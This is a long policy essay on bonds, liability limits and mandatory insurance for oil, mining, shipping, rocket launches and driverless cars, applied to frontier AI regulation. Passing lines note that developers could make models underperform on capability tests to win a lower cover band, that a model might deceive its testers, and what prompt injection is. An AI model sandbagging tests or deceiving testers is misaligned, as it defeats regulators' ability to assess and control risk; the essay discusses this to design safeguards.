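The main dispute is over how much to rely on the liability of former owners. A coalition of producers argues in IPAA's *Coalition Offshore Financial Assurance Comment Letter* (2026) that earlier federal law already protected taxpayers from almost all of the cost. BOEM now agrees that the 2024 rule ignored this protection and tied up money that companies could have spent on production. This is a strong argument if the only aim is to protect taxpayers, at least where a solvent former owner exists. But the current owner runs the platform, and a former owner's liability does not make a small company any less judgment-proof. A seller that expects to bear the cost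 may choose its buyer carefully or demand private security, which would restore some of the current owner's incentive to take care.

The rule's effect was never tested, because BOEM had still not demanded any of the new assurance by the time of the 2026 proposal. Several states and industry groups sued in June 2024. In April 2025 the government joined them in asking the court to pause the case, and the court agreed the same day. Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* dates the decision to rewrite the rule to 2 May 2025. The public could comment on the proposal until mid-May 2026, and the department had not issued a final rule by early October. In June it proposed lower bonds for oil and gas on federal land, according to World Oil's *DOI targets Biden-era oil and gas bonding rule in new proposal* (2026).

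Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule* cites a February 2024 GAO finding that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for decommissioning. Such delays can be a sign that a company is running out of money.

Cost explains much of the opposition. The department expects its proposal to save companies about $484m a year, and Offshore's *US Interior Department announces 'rollback' of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026) reports that small businesses would have carried roughly $6bn of the $6.9bn. The yearly saving is about 8% of the $6.2bn reduction. If that mostly reflects the price of bonds, weak companies pay far more than the 1% surety fee in the earlier AI example. At 8%, guaranteeing a $5bn AI bond could cost about $400m a year instead of $50m.

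### The hard-rock rule that never took effect

Reclamation bonds pay for expected work, but hard-rock mines, which produce metals such as copper, gold and uranium, can also release toxic substances that are expensive to clean up. Under the Superfund law of 1980, which deals with contaminated sites, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must require classes of facilities to show proof of financial responsibility "consistent with the degree and duration of risk".

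The law required the EPA to choose its priority industries by 1983. The agency chose none until 2009, after a lawsuit, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Environmental Groups’ Push to Impose Additional Financial Assurance Requirements*. It proposed a rule for hard-rock mines in January 2017 but abandoned it in February 2018, after other agencies and the industry persuaded it that existing programmes and modern mining methods made the rule unnecessary. Federal land managers already required reclamation bonds from hard-rock mines, and had stopped accepting self-bonds in 2001 after a series of bankruptcies. The proposed rule would have cost the industry between $111m and $171m a year, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Upholds US EPA Decision Not To Issue New Financial Assurance* (2019).

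Six environmental groups challenged the decision. They argued that "risk" in the statute included danger to health and the environment, while the EPA read it as the financial risk of a clean-up at public expense. The federal appeals court in Washington found the word ambiguous and accepted the agency's reading as reasonable, according to Justia's summary of *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019). It also held that the law did not oblige the EPA to issue requirements for this industry.

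The two readings can lead to very different rules. A mine might endanger its neighbours' health while creating little risk that the Treasury would have to pay, and on the EPA's reading it would need little or no assurance. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so a court would now have to decide for itself what "risk" meant in a new law. A legislature that wanted bonds for AI could avoid the argument by specifying which harms count and setting a minimum amount that applied if the regulator did nothing.

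### Why an AI catastrophe is harder to bond

A surface coal mine always leaves land to restore, and engineers know roughly what restoring it costs. Offshore oil operations will also need cleaning up, and the estimates of that cost come from what companies have reported spending on past work. An amount with a 50% chance of covering the offshore clean-up is about $35bn, while one with a 70% chance is about $41bn, or 17% more.

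The same method fails for a rare catastrophe. The developer with a 1% chance each year of causing a $100bn accident has no losses to cover in 99 years out of 100, so the smallest bond with at least a 70% chance of covering a year's losses is zero. Under Perrings's rule, which counts the worst credible loss in full, the bond is $100bn. For AI, the choice of method therefore matters far more than refining the estimate, and experience with mines offers little help in choosing between methods.

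Bonds have worked poorly for long-term water pollution, the part of mining most like AI risk. A regulator is not allowed to approve a coal mine that it expects to pollute water over the long term, so the first bond doesn't cover that pollution. If the pollution appears anyway, it is often late in the mine's life, when the company has little money left to increase its bond. Treatment may continue indefinitely. State regulators told GAO that sureties prefer short, well-defined obligations, and some states have turned to trust funds whose income pays for treatment. An AI regulator would repeat the mistake if it approved only systems it believed safe and set each bond by what it expected to happen.

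The Texas result applies more readily to AI, because the law there dealt with companies that could avoid paying for their accidents. It gives some reason to expect that small AI developers required to buy cover would take more care or leave risky work to richer companies. But providers of cover in Texas could check a producer's accident history, and the larger producers that took over the wells had better records. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and moving risky work to a larger company would reduce the danger only if that company were safer.

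## Proof of ability to pay for oil spills and rocket launches

Most tankers never have a serious spill and most rocket launches hurt nobody, so financial assurance for them covers accidents that will probably never happen, as it would for AI. A mine's reclamation bond, by contrast, covers cleanup that is expected. American law bases the required sum on a ship's size or, for a launch, on modelling of possible accidents.

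### A ship's certificate

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The act makes a ship's owner and operator strictly liable, up to a limit, for cleaning up a spill and for certain kinds of damage, such as lost earnings and harm to wildlife. They must also prove beforehand that they can pay up to that limit. The Coast Guard then issues a certificate of financial responsibility.

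Almost every large ship in American waters, foreign or domestic, needs a certificate. According to vLex's *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels) and OPA 90 Limits of Liability*, the act covers vessels over 300 gross tons (a measure of internal volume), except those that have no engine and carry no oil. Congress added tank vessels between 100 and 300 gross tons in 2010, but the Coast Guard didn't update its regulations to include them until *Financial Responsibility—Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds* (2021).

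The limits below are those that regulators set in 2023, when they last adjusted them widely for inflation.

| Source of the spill | Limit on liability | Cover the operator must show |
|---|---|---|
| Double-hulled tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $2,500 a gross ton, or $21.5m if that is more | The same amount |
| Ship over 300 gross tons that is not a tanker | $1,300 a gross ton, or $1.1m if that is more | The same amount |
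| Offshore oil platform in federal waters | All clean-up costs, plus $168m for damage | $35m to $150m, depending on the largest spill it could cause |
| Refinery or other onshore facility | $726m | None |

A double-hulled tanker of 100,000 gross tons needs $250m of cover for oil, plus $30m under the Superfund law for other hazardous substances. An operator with 20 such tankers needs only $280m in total, because the law requires cover only for the ship with the largest liability. This is reasonable for ships because they rarely have accidents at the same time, but it would be riskier for AI because a single flaw could affect every copy of a model at once.

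The formula does not account for how well the operator runs the ship, although it can account for a visible precaution such as a double hull. The rate for a single-hulled tanker is $4,000 a ton.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the Coast Guard accepts insurance, surety bonds or guarantees from other companies as proof that an operator can pay. It also accepts self-insurance if the operator's net worth and working capital in the United States are each at least the required sum. Working capital is a company's cash and other short-term assets minus its short-term debts. Testing it is useful because a company cannot quickly pay victims with assets that are slow to sell, such as a half-built ship.

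Victims can sue the guarantor directly. This matters because a ship's owner is often a foreign company with no assets except the ship, which may have sunk. Under the act, the guarantor cannot refuse to pay a victim because the owner missed a premium or lied on the application, as an ordinary insurer might. The guarantor can use any defence the owner has, such as that an act of war caused the spill, and it can refuse to pay if the owner caused the spill by wilful misconduct.

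Operating a ship without a certificate can cost much more than buying a guarantee. The Coast Guard can keep the ship out of port or stop it from leaving, and the government can seize it. The original act also allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, and the maximum has since risen with inflation.

### When the established insurers refused

Shipowners usually buy liability cover from protection and indemnity clubs, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. The clubs insure about nine-tenths of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They were willing to keep covering oil spills, but they refused to serve as guarantors under the new act. They objected to victims suing them directly and to losing the defences in their policies. Under their usual rules, a club reimburses an owner only after the owner has paid the victim.

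The Coast Guard issued its rule in July 1994. Tankers with engines had until 28 December of that year to comply, and tank barges had until July 1995. Shipping groups warned that tankers would stop calling at American ports, which would cut off much of the country's imported oil.

Before the deadline, new specialist companies such as Shoreline and SIGCo began selling the guarantees, and the tankers kept sailing. An owner could keep its club policy and pay one of these companies an extra fee to sign as guarantor.

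This history shows that a mandate can work even when existing insurers refuse to take part. But the new guarantors had an easier job than an AI guarantor would have. The act limited what they could owe, and the clubs still paid for most spills, so the guarantors mainly took on the risk that an owner and its club would not pay. An AI guarantor would probably have no such insurer to pay first, so it would have to bear the risk of the catastrophe itself.

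### The spill fund and its flat charge

If the spiller is unknown, refuses to pay or has reached its liability limit, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay for clean-up and damage, then try to recover the money from whoever is liable. A charge on oil has supplied much of the fund's income. The charge was most recently nine cents a barrel, under a law that ended it after 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

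At nine cents a barrel, the charge on a million-barrel cargo is $90,000 whether the tanker is the best-run in the world or the worst. Halving the chance of a spill doesn't reduce it. Shipowners also don't owe the charge themselves, because it falls on the refinery or importer. The charge could still reduce spills by making oil more expensive, so that people ship less of it, but nine cents is only about 0.1% of the price of an $80 barrel.

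A flat charge on the computing power that AI developers use would have the same weakness. It could build up a fund for victims, but careful and reckless developers would pay the same amount to train models of the same size. The fund's right to recover its money from developers would give them some reason to take care, though only up to the value of their assets.

### What Deepwater Horizon cost

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP's liability was then limited to $75m plus all clean-up costs. In 2018 BP put its total costs from the disaster at about $65bn.

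BP agreed to pay $8.1bn for harm to natural resources alone, which is 108 times the $75m limit. The $65bn is about 870 times the limit, but it is a less fair basis for comparison because it includes clean-up costs, which the act never limited, and fines, which the limit doesn't cover either.

The limit does not apply if the company, its employees or its contractors caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. The company also loses the limit if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help with the clean-up. Within weeks of its spill, BP promised to pay legitimate claims above the limit, and in 2014 a federal judge found it grossly negligent.

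A liability limit that disappears when a company breaks safety rules gives the company a good reason to follow them, but only if it has assets above the limit to lose. BP did, and it sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets to pay the bill. A small operator would have gone bankrupt, and its guarantor would have owed no more than the guaranteed sum. The most an offshore operator must guarantee is $150m, less than 0.25% of what BP paid. Because of the wilful misconduct defence, the guarantor may even owe nothing after some of the worst accidents.

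For AI, a legislature could remove a developer's liability limit in the same circumstances. In the earlier example of a $100bn accident, that would expose all of the developer's $10bn to claims. The other $90bn would still go unpaid unless the required cover was also much larger.

### How much cover a rocket needs

A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket from the United States. The FAA decides how much cover each launch requires by estimating its maximum probable loss. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines this as the largest loss reasonably expected, and includes a loss to outsiders only if its probability is at least one in ten million. The threshold for damage to government property is one in 100,000.

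If *L* is the loss to outsiders from one launch, the maximum probable loss *m* is roughly the amount for which

*probability (L > m) = 1 in 10,000,000*.

The company must insure against *m* or $500m, whichever is less. The FAA can require less if it finds that insurers do not offer that much cover at a reasonable cost. The cap for government property is $100m. A company can use money in escrow or its own reserves instead of insurance, but the FAA's *Financial Responsibility* describes insurance as the most common and preferred method. It also warns that the maximum probable loss is not the maximum possible loss.

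To find *m*, the FAA needs to know where the rocket will fly, how it might fail, where debris would land and how many people live there. Under the older method that the FAA (2021) described to Congress, officials estimated how many people debris would injure or kill. They used a factor of 1.5 around the launch site to allow for fires and collapsing buildings, valued each casualty at $3m, and added property damage. Since 2016 the FAA has used catastrophe modelling, the insurance industry's standard method, which simulates tens of thousands of accidents to estimate the probability of each level of loss.

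As with an oil spill guarantee, the launch company's insurer must pay even if the company has missed its premiums or gone bankrupt. The launch company, its customers and their contractors also agree not to sue one another over their own losses, so the policy mainly protects people who had no part in the launch. An AI rule could likewise have developers, cloud companies and business customers give up claims against one another, which would leave more of the cover for outsiders.

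If claims exceed the required insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5bn, adjusted for inflation since 1989 (roughly $4bn today). Congress must approve the payment, and launch companies pay no fee for the promise. Whoever is legally liable must cover any claims above the government's limit. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the year's defence bill extended the arrangement to September 2028.

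Inflation has gradually moved risk from insurers to the public, because the government's layer grows with prices while the $500m cap on insurance stays fixed. That $500m now buys about what $185m did in 1989.

### One licence in detail

The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for SpaceX's Falcon rockets at Kennedy Space Center in Florida shows how much the sum can vary. Most flights carrying SpaceX's own Starlink satellites needed $53m of cover for outsiders, while one large commercial satellite on a Falcon Heavy needed $500m. The difference could also depend on how SpaceX chose to fly. For a mission with the Dragon capsule, the requirements in April 2024 were:

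| | Booster does not return to land | Booster returns to land |
|---|---|---|
| Cover for outsiders during flight | $70m | $160m |
| Cover for government property during flight | $72m | $100m |

Bringing the booster back over land therefore raised the required cover by $118m. SpaceX could weigh the extra premium against the value of an easier recovery, without the FAA having to decide whether that recovery was worthwhile.

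Work on the ground had its own cover requirement, which could be larger than the one for the flight. For ground work before a crewed Dragon mission, SpaceX needed $235m of cover for third parties if the booster was not going to return to land. An AI rule could likewise require a separate amount of cover for training and testing.

Suppose a returning booster from a Dragon mission crashed and caused $1bn of successful claims by outsiders. The insurer would pay $160m, and the government could pay the other $840m if Congress agreed. If the claims came to $6bn, the government could pay about $4bn, leaving SpaceX with roughly $1.8bn. (SpaceX moved its Falcon rockets to a new type of licence before this one expired in March 2026, as the FAA reported, so the present requirements may differ.)

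The requirement for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, was set at the $500m cap. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for its third flight required SpaceX to show it could cover $48m in claims from activities before launch and $500m from the flight. Zafar, in *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*, reports the same $500m requirement for the ninth flight. The licence does not disclose the modelled loss, so the public cannot tell whether it was $500m or several times as much.

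### Why one in ten million?

The FAA set its threshold at one in ten million because it thought Congress wanted launch companies to have some insurance; it did not derive the figure from insurance data. It explained in 1996 that safety rules at government launch sites already kept the chance of an outside casualty to about one in a million. At a threshold of one in a million, the maximum probable loss would have been zero, and companies would have needed no insurance.

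Launch companies want to raise the probability threshold above which an accident counts towards the required sum. In the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), an industry committee proposed a threshold of one in a million. An accident with a one-in-two-million chance, which now counts in full, would then not count at all. The committee thinks better modelling would stop the required sums from falling to zero, and the FAA told it that negligible sums were unlikely.

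The committee also points to about 1,000 American launches since 1986 without an injury to anyone uninvolved in the launch. This is a good safety record, but it would be unsurprising even if the chance of such an injury were one in 1,000 per launch, which is 10,000 times the present threshold. Little of the record can be attributed to insurance, because the FAA separately limits the danger to the public before it allows a launch.

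The dollar value assigned to a casualty matters almost as much as the threshold. The FAA has used $3m per casualty since 1986, and casualties determine about four-fifths of the sums for flights. The Federal Emergency Management Agency valued a life at $7.5m in 2020, and using that figure could raise a typical $100m requirement to about $250m. The committee wants to keep the $3m, partly because it believes the industry as a whole could not obtain $300m to $400m of cover for each launch. Companies' ability to comply is a legitimate concern, but it is a poor reason to put a lower value on the harm. A regulator could instead estimate the full harm and openly cap what it asks companies to insure.

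The committee's complaint about secrecy is more persuasive. It asked to see the reports behind the FAA's modelling, and the FAA refused. A company that does not know why its required sum is high cannot easily redesign a launch to reduce it. The committee asks the FAA to show what contributes most to each sum, which would give companies a better incentive to make launches safer.

### A fixed sum for driverless cars

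California already applies financial assurance to one use of AI. Under a 2012 law, a company that wants to test a driverless car on public roads must have $5m in coverage through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. The amount is the same whether the company tests one car or several hundred.

The required $5m of cover can be too little even for an accident with one victim. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8m and $12m. It could pay because its parent was rich, but a start-up with only the required cover might have left her with less than she was owed. The $5m requirement alone would not have stopped Cruise from driving, but the state's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits within weeks.

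### Setting the sum for an AI model

Tonnage is a useful basis for setting a ship's insurance cover because a tanker cannot spill more oil than it carries. The closest AI equivalent is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers know this number before release and can measure it fairly easily, but it is a less reliable guide to potential harm. Suppose a law required $1bn of cover for a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, and proportionally less for models trained with fewer. A developer that learned to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute would need only $100m of cover, although the model would be just as dangerous.

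A modelled loss would measure the danger more directly, but nobody can yet simulate an AI catastrophe the way the FAA simulates falling debris. The FAA's threshold would also have the same weakness as a bond set by the worst credible loss, because a developer that halved its 1% chance of a $100bn accident would need just as much cover as before. The developer could leave the accident out of the calculation only by showing that its chance was below one in ten million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million independent, realistic trials without a failure. Most developers of powerful models would therefore need cover up to the legal cap, much as Starship did, so the calculation would produce a fixed sum.

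A legislature could instead start with a fixed sum, which would not require it to know the probabilities. But it would be difficult to choose a sum that suits both a small company with a modest model and a large company with a dangerous one. Offshore oil rules offer a useful compromise. An operator estimates the largest spill its platform could cause, and the regulator uses that estimate to place the operator in one of four bands, which require cover of $35m, $70m, $105m or $150m.

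For AI, the bands could depend on what a model can do in safety tests. To use invented figures, a law might require proof of ability to pay $500m for most frontier models and $5bn for one that could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. A regulator could apply such a rule without estimating the chance that anyone would misuse the model. Developers would have an incentive to make their models perform badly in the tests, so independent testers would need to run them. A developer could qualify for a lower band by removing the dangerous ability, if the testers could not easily restore it.

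This seems the most practical method for a first AI rule, though it would need regular revision. Congress set the maximum for offshore platforms at $150m in 1990, and it was still $150m when BP's well blew out 20 years later.

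## When liability insurance reduces harm

A law that requires companies to carry enough insurance to pay every victim can lead to more accidents, because an insured company no longer pays for the harm it causes. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, notes that people in the early nineteenth century would have thought liability insurance immoral, and that the Soviet Union banned it. By 1990, insurers made about 93% of all tort liability payments in the United States.

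Insurance also gives the insurer a reason to prevent accidents, since it has to pay for them. Harm falls only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the policyholder's weaker incentive to take care causes.

### How much the insurer can see

Shavell gives the example of a firm that has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm and can cut that chance to 7% with a $1,000 precaution. The precaution is worth buying because it reduces expected harm by $3,000. An insurer that can see whether the firm has taken the precaution would charge $10,000 for full cover without it and $7,000 with it, so the firm spends $1,000 on the precaution to save $3,000 on its premium.

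If the insurer cannot see the precaution, a fully insured firm pays $10,000 with or without it, so it has no reason to spend the extra $1,000. The insurer can respond by selling only $60,000 of cover. The firm then bears the other $40,000 of a loss, so the precaution saves it an average of $1,200, which is more than the $1,000 it spends. The insurer can therefore expect the firm to take the precaution and charge $4,200 for the policy, which is 7% of $60,000.

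Partial cover would not work for the $10bn developer in the earlier example, because precaution would be worth the cost to it only if it had at least $60bn of its own money at stake. An insurer that wants this developer to be careful has to find out what the developer is doing. If insurers cannot do that, forbidding cover may work better than requiring it, as Shavell points out.

### The insurer's tools

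Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) describes how insurers influence their customers, as does a shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. The most basic tool is price. An insurer asks detailed questions and may inspect the site before selling a policy, then adjusts the premium to the customer's accident record. Insurers also pool their data on losses, which helps small insurers with too few customers to estimate risks alone.

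A premium discount for a precaution lets each developer decide whether to take it, whereas a regulator's order would require all of them to take it. If the discount is $500m, a developer that can install the precaution for $300m will do so, while one that would have to spend $700m will pay the higher premium instead.

Some insurers monitor customers after selling them a policy. American car insurers offer drivers a chance at a discount if they agree to have their driving monitored. Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, who found that safer drivers tended to accept monitoring and then became 30% safer. An AI insurer could similarly ask for a developer's test results and reports of near misses.

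When a precaution is easy to check, insurers can refuse to sell cover without it. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for proof of identity beyond a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack a model that reads it.

Insurers also advise companies on safety. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect a landfill's construction and waste disposal, and product insurers review designs and warning labels. This advice can help because a company may know which precautions it has taken but not how much each one reduces risk. But courts can hold insurers liable for careless safety advice, which gives them a reason to offer less.

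Insurers can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. American car insurers finance an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. One driver would get only a tiny share of the benefit of a better crash test, but a few large insurers can agree to split the cost.

After an accident, the insurer can refuse to pay if the customer lied on its application or broke the policy's terms. The insurer therefore has to investigate closely only the customers that make claims, which saves money on checking. But a refusal leaves victims unpaid, so American law makes the guarantors of ships pay even when the owner has lied. A similar rule for AI would protect victims but weaken the threat against dishonest developers. The insurer could try to recover its money from the developer afterwards, but a developer worth $10bn could not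 repay a $100bn claim.

### The dispute over private regulation

Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers can often regulate safety better than governments do. A government agency doesn't pay for the accidents that its standards fail to prevent, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can also require it, cut its premiums and win customers from its rivals. Ben-Shahar and Logue point to workers' compensation, under which American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. There is some evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied premiums to an employer's injury record, especially at larger firms.

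Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two legal scholars, think most of what insurers do to reduce harm only limits the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. Suppose a factory would have 10 accidents a year without insurance and 15 with it, and the insurer's inspections bring the number down to 12. The factory still has more accidents than it would have had uninsured. Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers profit much from prevention, because once an insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium.

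Insurers may not want risks to fall very far. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that each insurer gains in the short term when its customers have fewer accidents, but that insurers as a group need risk to persist because otherwise nobody would buy insurance. A mandate weakens this motive, since customers must keep buying cover even when the risk is small.

Both sides have many examples. In support of the sceptics, Trout cites a study that found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful, and another that found insurers mostly taught employers how to avoid discrimination lawsuits rather than how to treat workers better.

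Trout decides when each side is right by asking what companies would do without insurance. A company that judged its risks correctly and would pay for all the harm it caused would already take the right amount of care, so insurance could not improve on that. Insurance could make a company more careful if it is judgment-proof, overconfident or counting on a government rescue. In the factory example, careful management might have held accidents to five a year, in which case an insurer could bring the number below 10 even after allowing for the carelessness that insurance causes.

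Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concludes that frontier AI has many such problems and that a well-designed insurance mandate could reduce them. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, and his employer did not fund it.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The clearest evidence that insurance pricing changes behaviour comes from petrol stations. Older underground fuel tanks were made of bare steel, which rusts and lets fuel leak into groundwater. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to prove that they could pay for leaks, usually with at least $1m of cover per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that provided this cover at the same price whatever the tank's condition.

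By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund, so owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of records on individual sites to compare Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds.

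After the change, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved about $400m at an average clean-up cost of $125,000. Leaks fell because owners closed or replaced leak-prone tanks before they failed.

Researchers studying insurance often cannot tell whether cover makes companies careless or careless companies buy more cover. That was less of a problem here, because both careful and careless owners had good reason to use the subsidised state fund while it existed. Michigan also expected a larger leak problem than other states when it closed its fund, so an improvement already under way probably doesn't explain the result. Some owners might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they risked a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report one.

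But the study shows only that insurance priced by risk led to fewer leaks than cover sold at a flat price. It doesn't show that either was safer than having no insurance. The insurers also had an easy task, since they could ask about a tank's age and material and learn from thousands of leaks a year. Trout cites the study as evidence about catastrophic pollution, but his definition of a catastrophe starts at $100m, 800 times the average clean-up cost for these leaks.

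Like small AI developers, petrol stations can cause harm that costs more than the business is worth, for instance when a fuel tank leaks badly. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work for small firms like these even when fines and safety mandates do not, because they can escape a fine by going bankrupt and any firm may ignore a mandate.

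### Pollution insurance in China

Insurance against more routine pollution has a worse record of reducing harm. Trout cites two studies of Chinese pollution liability insurance. Chen and colleagues (2022) found that insured firms polluted more, while Shi and colleagues (2023) found at best a weak improvement.

Trout attributes these results to the type of risk. Insurers have less reason to invest in preventing frequent, minor pollution than in preventing a possible disaster. Another possible reason is that everyday emissions rarely lead to lawsuits, so reducing them would save the insurer little. The findings are only weak evidence about rare AI catastrophes, but they are a good reason not to assume that insurance will make an industry safer.

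### What cyber insurers could not measure

Cyber insurance is more like AI insurance, because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt to new defences. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurers did little to improve their customers' security. The insurers struggled to measure how secure a company was, so they set premiums mostly by things they could easily check, such as its size and industry. A company that improved its security on its own might see little change in its premium.

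After an attack, insurers sometimes hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about the client's security confidential. This helped the client in court but made it harder for anyone to learn from the attack.

Riedenstein (2025) is more positive in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, and credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts could be right. An insurer can easily check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, but not whether its staff would notice a skilled intruder. Similarly, an AI insurer could confirm that a developer keeps its model weights on a restricted network much more easily than that the model would not deceive its testers.

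Trout accepts that insurers may be unable to price each AI developer's technology accurately. His reply is that even crude prices can limit how much risky activity takes place. Suppose an insurer cannot tell whether a developer has taken the $300m precaution, which would halve its 1% yearly chance of a $100bn accident. The insurer therefore charges every developer $1bn a year for full cover. Three developers with different earnings would respond as follows:

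| Yearly earnings before safety and insurance costs | Best outcome for society | What the developer does at the $1bn premium |
|---|---|---|
| $400m | Shut the system down | Shuts it down |
| $900m | Run it with the precaution | Shuts it down |
| $1.2bn | Run it with the precaution | Runs it without the precaution |

The premium stops the $400m system, which does more harm than good, and this supports Trout's argument. But it also stops the $900m system, which with the precaution would have been worth $100m a year to society. The richest developer skips the precaution because taking it would not reduce the premium, and society loses $200m a year as a result.

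Crude pricing is therefore most useful if developers are releasing too many risky systems too quickly, as Trout suspects. The prices also have to be roughly right on average. If the insurer charged $100m instead of $1bn, all three developers would run their systems and none would take the precaution. Cyber insurers can correct such mistakes as claims come in, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have to set its price without a record of claims to learn from.

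### Which risks get an insurer's attention

Insurers work hardest on large policies for a few customers. Inspecting one company with a $500m policy costs far less than inspecting 5,000 homes insured for $100,000 each, although the total cover is the same. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100m. Insurers also have more reason to study a risk in advance if a single claim could ruin them. This is encouraging for frontier AI, where a handful of developers would each need a very large policy.

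Insurers find it harder to prevent deliberate misuse than accidents, partly because criminals change their methods. A terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon is not the insurer's customer, so the developer's premium doesn't deter them.

Insurers also struggle when harm appears long after its cause. People who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought lawsuits decades later, when a higher premium could no longer change what their employers had done. Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, counts "underwriting hazard" as a form of moral hazard. An underwriter may underprice liability policies to win business now and leave the claims to a successor. An AI insurer would face both problems if someone used a model to design a pathogen and released it years later.

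### Mutual and investor-owned insurers

Policyholders, rather than investors, own a mutual insurer, so the companies it insures benefit directly when it prevents accidents. These companies also know their industry well enough to recognise bad practice, and they have a reason to press each other to be careful because they share the cost of each other's accidents. According to Trout, nearly all of the most prominent cases of insurers acting as successful regulators involve mutuals.

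This record may exaggerate the advantage of mutual ownership, because companies that already trust one another and care about safety may be more likely to form a mutual. Investor-owned insurers can also gain expertise by specialising, as American Nuclear Insurers did by employing engineers who inspect the power plants it covers.

An AI mutual could borrow engineers from its members to help it understand their systems, but the members would be rivals and might be reluctant to reveal their secrets. They might also share the same optimism about their technology and set premiums too low. Requiring the mutual to pass part of the risk to outside insurers would help, because those insurers would set their own price. A captive insurer provides even less of a check, because it is owned by the developer it insures.

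### Competition between insurers

Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to make insurers look for better precautions, while Abraham and Schwarcz expect it to discourage them from paying for prevention. The effect may depend on what an insurer invests in. If it gets better at recognising safe companies, it can keep its method secret and attract those companies with lower premiums. Safety research is harder to profit from, because the results may also help its rivals' customers.

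Trout cites evidence from Swiss housing insurance that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses than competing insurers do. Competition can also push premiums too low in a new market, where insurers undercharge to win customers and collect data. A single AI insurer would avoid both problems, but a developer whose risk it misjudged could not switch to another insurer.

### Why the liability rule matters

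An insurer has a financial reason to prevent harm only if it would have to pay for that harm. The Institute for Law & AI makes this point against relying on insurance alone in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

Under a negligence rule, an insurer may prefer low safety standards. Courts are supposed to ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, but they tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. If every developer leaves out a precaution, a court may not consider the omission negligent, and the insurer would then not have to pay.

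Suppose one insurer fully covers five developers, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $100bn accident. None of them takes a $300m precaution that would halve this risk, so courts don't require it. The insurer then funds research that proves the precaution's value. Four developers adopt it, and courts begin to treat it as due care.

| | Expected harm a year | Insurer's expected claims under negligence | Insurer's expected claims under strict liability |
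|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | $5bn | Nothing | $5bn |
| After four developers adopt the precaution | $3bn | $1bn | $3bn |

The research reduces expected harm by $2bn a year. Under strict liability, it saves the insurer the same amount. Under negligence, it costs the insurer $1bn a year because the fifth developer now falls below the legal standard, so the insurer would have done better not to do the research. The insurer does have a reason to make the fifth developer catch up, so insurance under a negligence rule can help bring the worst companies up to the usual standard without raising that standard.

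The problem is worst when a single insurer covers the whole industry, since a higher standard exposes all its slower customers to liability at once. A monopoly insurer that would invest heavily in safety research under strict liability might avoid that research under negligence. Trout thinks the insurer's behaviour would also depend on how predictably standards changed, because an insurer can profit from standards that rise gradually and steadily reduce claims. The insurer could also charge the fifth developer more when renewing its policy.

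Hiding evidence of carelessness is less useful under strict liability, because a developer owes damages for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. An insurer could still pay lawyers to argue that another company's system caused the accident.

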